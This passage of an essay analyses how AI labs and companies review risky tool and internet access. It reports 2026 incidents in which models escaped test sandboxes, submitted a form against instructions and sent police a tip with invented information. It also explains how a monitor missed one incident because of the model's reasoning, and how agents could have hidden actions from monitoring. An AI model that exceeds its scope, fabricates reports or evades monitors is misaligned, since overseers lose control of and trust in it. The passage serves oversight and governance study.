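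AISI has since promised to check that each task has a permitted solution and to use live monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope. It will also require internet access to be "actively justified rather than a default". AISI does not say in its summary who will review evaluators' justifications or what form they must take.

### Anthropic's conditions for going online

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its security work earlier in the year had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. For a new evaluation, they work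 roughly like this:

1. The evaluator builds a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted outside connection goes to the model itself.
2. Under close supervision, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, and confirms that the task has a solution inside the permitted scope.
3. The evaluator writes the scope into every prompt: the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. The boundaries are instructions not to use the internet, instead of claims that there is no internet.
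4. Someone verifies the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation begins.
5. A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared scope. This is close to an individual review of a high-risk tool, but it emphasizes controls. The published practices do not require the evaluator to show that a stored copy of the web would not be enough, or name anyone who must sign off. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

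The fourth step addresses the July failure most directly. It has to be a test of the machines rather than a question to the partner, because the partner was as mistaken as Anthropic. The third step is useful but weaker. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a later case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted an online form although it had been instructed to stop before submitting. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The system flagged the tip as spam and did not forward it.

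*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes those cases and covers more than cybersecurity tests. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. They matter here because most reviewers would think a web-browsing test harmless, since nobody asks the model to attack anything, yet the model can still send something to a real office. In response, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. The Tribune reports that when Anthropic tested the new blocking tools, they stopped all the known cases. This is encouraging but does not show how the tools would handle a new case.

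Anthropic's experience with training environments suggests how such reviews can weaken. In April, before it discovered any of these incidents, it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for faults. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could be used in training again. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

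### OpenAI's requirements for Astra

Unlike the other two incidents, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident happened because the isolation failed in an environment that was meant to be closed. A check of the settings might have found nothing wrong, so OpenAI needed stronger isolation and a way to catch models that got past it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new requirements on 18 August. OpenAI had first paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then considered each workload individually before letting it resume. The strictest requirements apply to cyber-related work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability. In August, OpenAI was still keeping many of these workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

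OpenAI also changed how it handles uncertain alerts. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so a run could continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. Anthropic's new classifier is faster when it works, because it blocks suspicious actions before they run.

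These requirements did not prevent another lapse. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. The lapse came about a month after OpenAI announced stricter network isolation, which is a good reason to repeat the connection test before every run instead of relying on an earlier approval.

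OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that the models practise in an "offline world" of stored web material, and that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. That makes it harder for an evaluator to claim there is no alternative to live access. A stored copy may not show how an agent behaves on a site that responds to what the agent sends, but an evaluator who asks for a live connection should now have to state which part of the test a copy cannot support.

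### Safety cases for training runs

In September OpenAI also proposed safety cases for the training of new frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as development. Covering development matters because all the incidents above happened during testing, and several involved models that the public could not yet use.

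A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. An invented example for an offline training run might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Failed connection tests, and failed attempts by other models to get out | A configuration error or an unknown flaw |
| If it does get out, staff will stop it before it causes serious harm | Timed drills, including at night | A monitor that misses the activity |
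| The model is unlikely to attack anyone | Its behaviour in earlier tests | A new situation that the tests did not cover |

The 2026 incidents cast doubt on the claim in every row. OpenAI's isolation failed in July, and a setting was wrong in September. Anthropic reported in September that its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the earlier incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The second and third claims can therefore fail together, since the reasoning that leads a model to attack may also mislead the monitor. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably.

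A safety case is an argument that an activity is safe enough. Unlike a justification record, it need not cover whether the activity is necessary. An open internet connection could have a good safety case even if a stored copy of the web would have served equally well. An organisation that adopts safety cases for internet access should therefore keep asking whether the access is needed and what the alternatives are.

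By November OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and says that a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the September proposal would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it, but he was not sure that it would be enough.

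### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI has described its decision-makers in the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Once a model reaches the critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI said in August that it would revise this policy. The November account says only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations, so it is unclear how many safety cases reach the group.

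The advisory group is separate from the researchers who want to train a model, which gives some separation of duties. But the leaders who make the final decision also want the company to have better models, and the people whose systems a model might attack have no vote. AISI and Anthropic have said less about who decides. In each case, outsiders know that someone must justify or examine live access, but not which person accepts the remaining risk.

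| Organisation | What must exist before live access | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | An active justification | Who approves it, and the standard it has to meet |
| Anthropic, outside cyber tests | A declared scope, and a judgement that monitoring can reliably halt a run that leaves it | Who signs, and how reliable is reliable enough |
| OpenAI, frontier training | Safeguards good enough to "justify broader internet access" | What those improvements would be, as Engadget points out |

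Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A full account of a sandbox's defences could also help an attacker. There is less reason to keep the approval criteria secret, since a standard such as "no model goes online until staff have stopped a test run within five minutes" reveals very little about how the sandbox works.

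Outside assessors could check evidence that is not public. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send a team of six for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

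OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Readers also cannot tell from an assessor's report whether the company has fixed the problems found. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

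## What review costs in speed and what it catches

After the 2026 incidents, AI laboratories paused some of their work for weeks. A company with several hundred ordinary tools cannot stop that long for each one, so it needs to know roughly how much harm review prevents and how much delay it causes. There is no known controlled study of tool sign-off. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software changes, which many companies send to an outside approver before release.

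### DORA's survey of outside approval

DORA is a Google Cloud research programme on how organisations build and release software. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or near software teams. DORA sorted them into four groups, from elite to low, by how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail, and how long the team takes to restore service. The low performers, 12% of the sample, typically needed one to six months to release a change, and 46% to 60% of their changes failed.

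Some organisations required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. Their respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes and found no evidence that it was. Respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

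Even with the 2.6 figure, most respondents under formal approval could have been outside the low-performing group. If half of all respondents had faced formal approval, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the rest. The figure is also partly circular, because two of the four performance measures are about speed. A board that added three weeks to every change could push a team towards the low group even if it stopped some bad releases. The finding about failed changes matters more for tool sign-off, because sign-off is meant to prevent harm.

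Neither finding shows what approval causes. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, surveyed them once, and analysed correlations in their answers. It notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so a heavy process may be a result of a bad record as well as a cause. The link between change approval and performance was among the statistically weaker ones in DORA's model. Toby Weston, an engineer at Deutsche Bank, writes in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that a DORA survey measures perceptions, and that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly than weaker ones.

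*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported earlier results that are more relevant to tiered review. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, teams performed worse if they needed outside approval for every change, and better if they used peer review or had no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, which is mildly reassuring for a company that reviews only its most dangerous tools. But the 2019 survey found a link between low performance and approval for "significant" changes, which sounds like a similar policy.

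DORA's most recent reports focus on AI. *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 survey responses, found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts a temporary fall in productivity when organisations adopt AI. InfoQ (2026) lists the causes as learning new ways of working, checking AI-written code, and adapting testing and change approval to the larger volume. As far as is known, neither report retested outside approval, and DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 data.

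### The FCA's million changes

*Implementing technology change*, a 2021 review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, relies mainly on company records rather than opinions. The FCA collected data from 23 retail, wholesale and insurance firms on more than a million changes they made in 2019.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
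| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. The FCA questions how much assurance such boards provide. It suggests that many act more like flight control, which implies they coordinate changes without testing whether those changes are safe.

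A good board could also approve 90% of proposals if teams fixed or withdrew the weak ones before the meeting. The higher incident rate for major changes does not show whether boards work, because firms classify changes as major when they expect more risk, and nobody knows how the same changes would have fared without a board. The emergency changes give more reason to doubt the value of long reviews, because firms rushed them through a shortened process, yet they caused slightly fewer new incidents than other changes. The FCA suggests this may be because an incident was already open for the same problem.

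Other findings support oversight. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that managed risk day to day also did better than those that did so occasionally. Small, frequent releases were associated with fewer incidents, as DORA would predict. However, firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the approach DORA studies, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA drew no firm conclusion about DevOps because there were so few firms. In the Team Topologies article, Mike Long, who runs a company called Kosli that sells tools for tracking software changes, cites the FCA's review as support for DevOps but doesn't mention the governance results or the higher failure rate.

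### Why a new tool differs from a code change

Unlike a failed code change, a dangerous tool may work as designed. In the invented support-agent theft, the customer lookup and the page fetcher both did what their developers intended. The FCA counts an incident when a service stops or gets worse, so its figures would probably not include that theft.

Review delays also matter more when changes are frequent. The firms in the FCA's review made 35,000 changes each on average, and adding a week to every change would be unworkable. A week's wait is more acceptable for a tool that an agent will use for years. Security reviewers also look for different things than teammates do. DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish, and recommends that a teammate approve it during code review. A teammate is well placed to find a bug, but may share the team's mistaken belief about which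 database a password gives access to.

DORA found support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which fail more often. This part of DORA's argument probably applies to tools, because a sponsor might save up permission requests in the same way. If the retailer's head of support expected to wait a month for each decision, they could sensibly ask for permission to handle refunds, gift cards and address changes all at once. Slow review could then produce broader tools than fast review.

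DORA also keeps a role for boards in business decisions that need senior sign-off, such as weighing an earlier launch against business risk. Helen Marsh's decision to accept wrong refunds is similar.

### How half a day's work takes two weeks

Some of the delay in an approval comes from the work itself. At Morgan Stanley, one engineer counted 81 steps to get the paperwork approved for a single line of code, according to the Team Topologies article. But a request can also spend most of its time waiting for a reviewer who is busy with something else. A standard formula from queueing theory estimates the total:

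average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews that the reviewer can finish in a week, and arrivals are the average number of new requests in a week. The formula assumes that:

- requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate
- most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution)
- one reviewer takes the requests in order, and nobody withdraws one
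- capacity exceeds arrivals, and the queue has had time to settle

Suppose one person can complete 10 reviews in a five-day week, at an average of half a day each.

| New requests a week | Average time from request to decision |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.6 working days |
| 5 | 1 working day |
| 8 | 2.5 working days |
| 9 | 5 working days |
| 9.5 | 10 working days |
| 9.9 | 50 working days |

At 9.5 requests a week, the average request spends two weeks in the system, although the reviewer works on it for only half a day. The reviewer has enough time overall for all the requests, but can't save the idle hours from a Monday with no requests for a Thursday when six arrive.

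A small rise in demand can cause a large delay. When requests rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a week, the average turnaround time quadruples. Google Cloud warns that testing and change approvals often become bottlenecks as developers produce code faster. Tool reviews could become a bottleneck too, now that coding agents help write so many new tools.

Tiering can cut the average time from two weeks to under a day if it sends only 1.9 of the 9.5 requests to the reviewer. That estimate is a little low because the requests that still reach the reviewer are the hard ones. If each takes a full day, the reviewer can finish only five a week, and the average time is 1.6 working days. Someone also has to do the light reviews, and if the same person does them, they stay in the same queue.

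The formula is better at showing this pattern than at predicting dates. If every review took exactly half a day, the average time at 9.5 requests a week would be about one week instead of two. If requests arrived in bunches, as they might just before a product launch, the average would be longer.

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost on average if

chance of a dangerous flaw × chance that review prevents the harm × size of the harm > cost of review + cost of delay

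The refund tool would save 280 staff hours a month compared with processing refunds by hand. At $25 an hour, a two-week delay costs about $3,200. Ten hours of work by the sponsor and the security engineer might cost another $800, for a rough total of $4,000.

Suppose that a review costs $4,000, that 2% of tools like this have a dangerous flaw, and that review prevents the harm in half of those cases. If the harm would be $500,000, the expected benefit is 2% × 50% × $500,000 = $5,000, so the review is worth its cost. If the harm would be only $20,000, the expected benefit is $200, and the review is not worth its cost. The review breaks even when the harm would be $400,000.

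A shorter queue makes more reviews worthwhile. If the decision took 0.6 working days instead of ten, the delay would cost about $200, and the total cost of the review would fall to $1,000. The review would then be worth its cost for any potential harm above $100,000.

The harm in the formula should be what the tool could do if nobody had reviewed it. The head of support first asked for a refund tool that could pay out $3.6 million in two hours, and with that harm, the expected benefit of review is $36,000. The approved tool can lose at most $8,000 overnight, so using its harm instead would make the review look wasteful. Much of the improvement between the requested tool and the approved one came from filling in the record.

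All three inputs on the benefit side are hard to estimate for rare, severe harms. Suppose a company has registered 50 tools and found no dangerous flaws. If 2% of tools had such a flaw, the company would still have a 36% chance of finding none. Its record is compatible with any rate from zero to about 6%, so the expected benefit of a review could be between $0 and $15,000.

The size of the harm is even less certain. If 99 of every 100 harmful flaws cost $20,000 and the last one costs $50 million, the average is about $520,000, which justifies a review. But a company that had seen thirty such incidents would probably have seen only the $20,000 kind, so its own records would make reviews look unjustified.

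The three inputs can also depend on each other. If review prevents half of the ordinary flaws but only a tenth of the $50 million ones, its expected benefit falls from about $5,200 to $1,200, which is less than its $4,000 cost. Reviewers may well be worst at finding the most expensive flaws, because nobody has seen them before.

A company can still use the formula to work out how common serious flaws must be for review to be worth the money. If a review costs $4,000 and prevents half of all $500,000 harms, it saves money when more than 1.6% of tools have a flaw that would cause such a harm. People who disagree about the review can then argue about whether the real rate is higher than that. They should also count harm to customers and other outsiders, which may never appear in the company's accounts. A company that could not survive the worst loss has good reason to spend more on review than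 the average loss would justify, just as people buy insurance.

### Going around the review

These calculations assume that sponsors wait for a decision. A developer who faces a two-week queue could instead run the tool on a personal laptop, add a new function to a server that already has approval, or use an approved shell to contact the payment system directly. OpenAI warns that awkward controls push users towards less governed alternatives. Bain & Company, a consultancy, argues that AI projects without the right model for involving risk teams may stall or go ahead in ways that increase the company's exposure. Neither says how often this happens.

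Review prevents less harm when people bypass it. If review would prevent half of the harm from dangerous tools but 30% of those tools never go through it, it prevents only 35% of the harm. The real figure may be lower, because the sponsors of the riskiest tools expect the longest reviews and have the most reason to avoid them. An unregistered tool also has no owner, limits or expiry date, so the company may learn about it only after something goes wrong.

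A manager who watches only the queue could mistake bypassing for an improvement. If teams bypass review for 1.5 of the 9.5 weekly requests, the average time to a decision drops from two weeks to half a week.

A gateway can block many of these routes if only approved servers hold the credentials. Sponsors may then start describing ordinary requests as emergencies. In the FCA's review, emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links heavy use of emergency changes to old technology and does not accuse firms of evading review. A high share of emergencies is therefore only a reason to look at individual cases.

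### Ways to shorten review

The easiest remedy with any evidence behind it is to explain the process. DORA's 1.8 figure is only a correlation, but a page that tells sponsors what to submit, who will read it and how long it usually takes is little work to write. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, found in a survey that approval chains involving the team's own manager worked better than single-step outside approvals. The company thinks other departments respond faster to managers who have already checked a request. A manager could do the same for a tool request, as long as someone independent still makes the decision.

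*Pre-approved patterns* take requests out of the queue. The security team writes down when a tool may go live without individual review, such as when it only reads public data and uses a login that the team issues. DORA similarly warns against treating all changes equally. Under GitLab's *Security Change Management Procedure*, for example, teams handle minor changes internally, standard changes need peer review and approval from the teams they affect, and high-risk changes form a separate class. The queue formula is a strong argument for such patterns, but it does not show that the tools let through are safe, so a random sample of them still needs a full review.

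The evidence for automated checks is moderate. In the FCA's review, firms that used automation, a modular architecture and frequent releases had higher success rates, but these practices went together, so the FCA cannot isolate the effect of automation. For the refund tool, software could repeat the $101 call and the burst test on every new version. This would have revealed within minutes that a second session reset the hourly count, though a person would still have had to decide whether an $8,000 loss was acceptable.

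There is less evidence for early consultation. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* lists earlier attention to security among the practices that drive performance. Bain describes an unnamed bank that added risk specialists to its product teams and saw fewer handoffs and faster delivery, but gives no figures. The idea is plausible because a $500 limit is easier to change before anyone has built the tool. But early consultation can make the review less independent, since an adviser who helped design the controls will find it harder to reject them. The retailer could have one security engineer advise the sponsor and another carry out the review.

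A response deadline does not give the reviewer more hours. If the reviewer can handle 10 requests a week and receives 9.5, the queueing model implies that about 61% of requests would miss a one-week deadline. Raising capacity to 11 reviews a week would cut the average turnaround from ten working days to about three, so a few extra hours of a reviewer's time could achieve more than a deadline. If the retailer sets a deadline anyway, requests that miss it should go to a more senior person, because automatic approval would reward sponsors for submitting records that take a long time to check.

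A fixed wait is sometimes useful, and sponsors can plan around it if they know about it in advance. GitLab's *Change Management* requires at least two weeks' notice for planned changes of the highest criticality so that the people affected can prepare.

*Time-limited trials* give the team part of the benefit while the full review continues. They are suitable when something other than the model caps the possible loss. A trial can measure common errors, but it reveals little about rare attacks. If an attack happens once a year on average, a four-week trial has only about a 7% chance of encountering one. A trial with no attacks is therefore weak evidence for removing the cap.

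### Measuring whether review works

The following measures are more informative than the number of reviews completed, which doesn't show whether the reviews did any good. Each can still mislead when read alone.

| Measure | Sign that review is working | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests narrowed | Tools go live with fewer permissions than sponsors first asked for | Sponsors may ask for too much so that they have something to give up |
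| Faults found | Reviewers' own tests contradict claims in the records | A fall can mean better requests or less careful reviewers |
| Planted faults caught | Reviewers reject requests that someone has deliberately made unsafe | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Time to decision, by tier | Decisions are quick and few requests wait much longer than average | The time also falls when teams stop applying |
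| Bypasses | Scans and logs show few calls to unregistered tools | The company counts only the bypasses it can detect |
| Incidents by approval status | Reviewed tools cause less harm than similar tools that nobody reviewed | Incidents are rare, and the riskiest tools get the most review |

DORA suggests two further measures that a company could adapt: the share of requests at each risk level that need manual approval, and how confident team members are that they know the steps. The second requires a survey, but it may show that the process is confusing before people start avoiding it.

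A company should compare incidents only between tools in the same tier. Otherwise it could see that reviewed tools cause more trouble and wrongly conclude that review is useless, a mistake that is also easy to make with the FCA's figures. Ideally, it would randomly assign borderline tools to a full or a light review, then compare the results. But if review cut the share of tools with harmful flaws from 2% to 1%, a reliable comparison would need about 2,300 tools in each group. Few companies have that many, so most would have to pool their records.

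The company can measure the reviewer's catch rate much sooner by planting faults. If someone slips 20 unsafe requests into the queue over a year and the reviewer catches 10, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 70%. That range is wide, but it would replace the invented 50% in the break-even test with a measured estimate.
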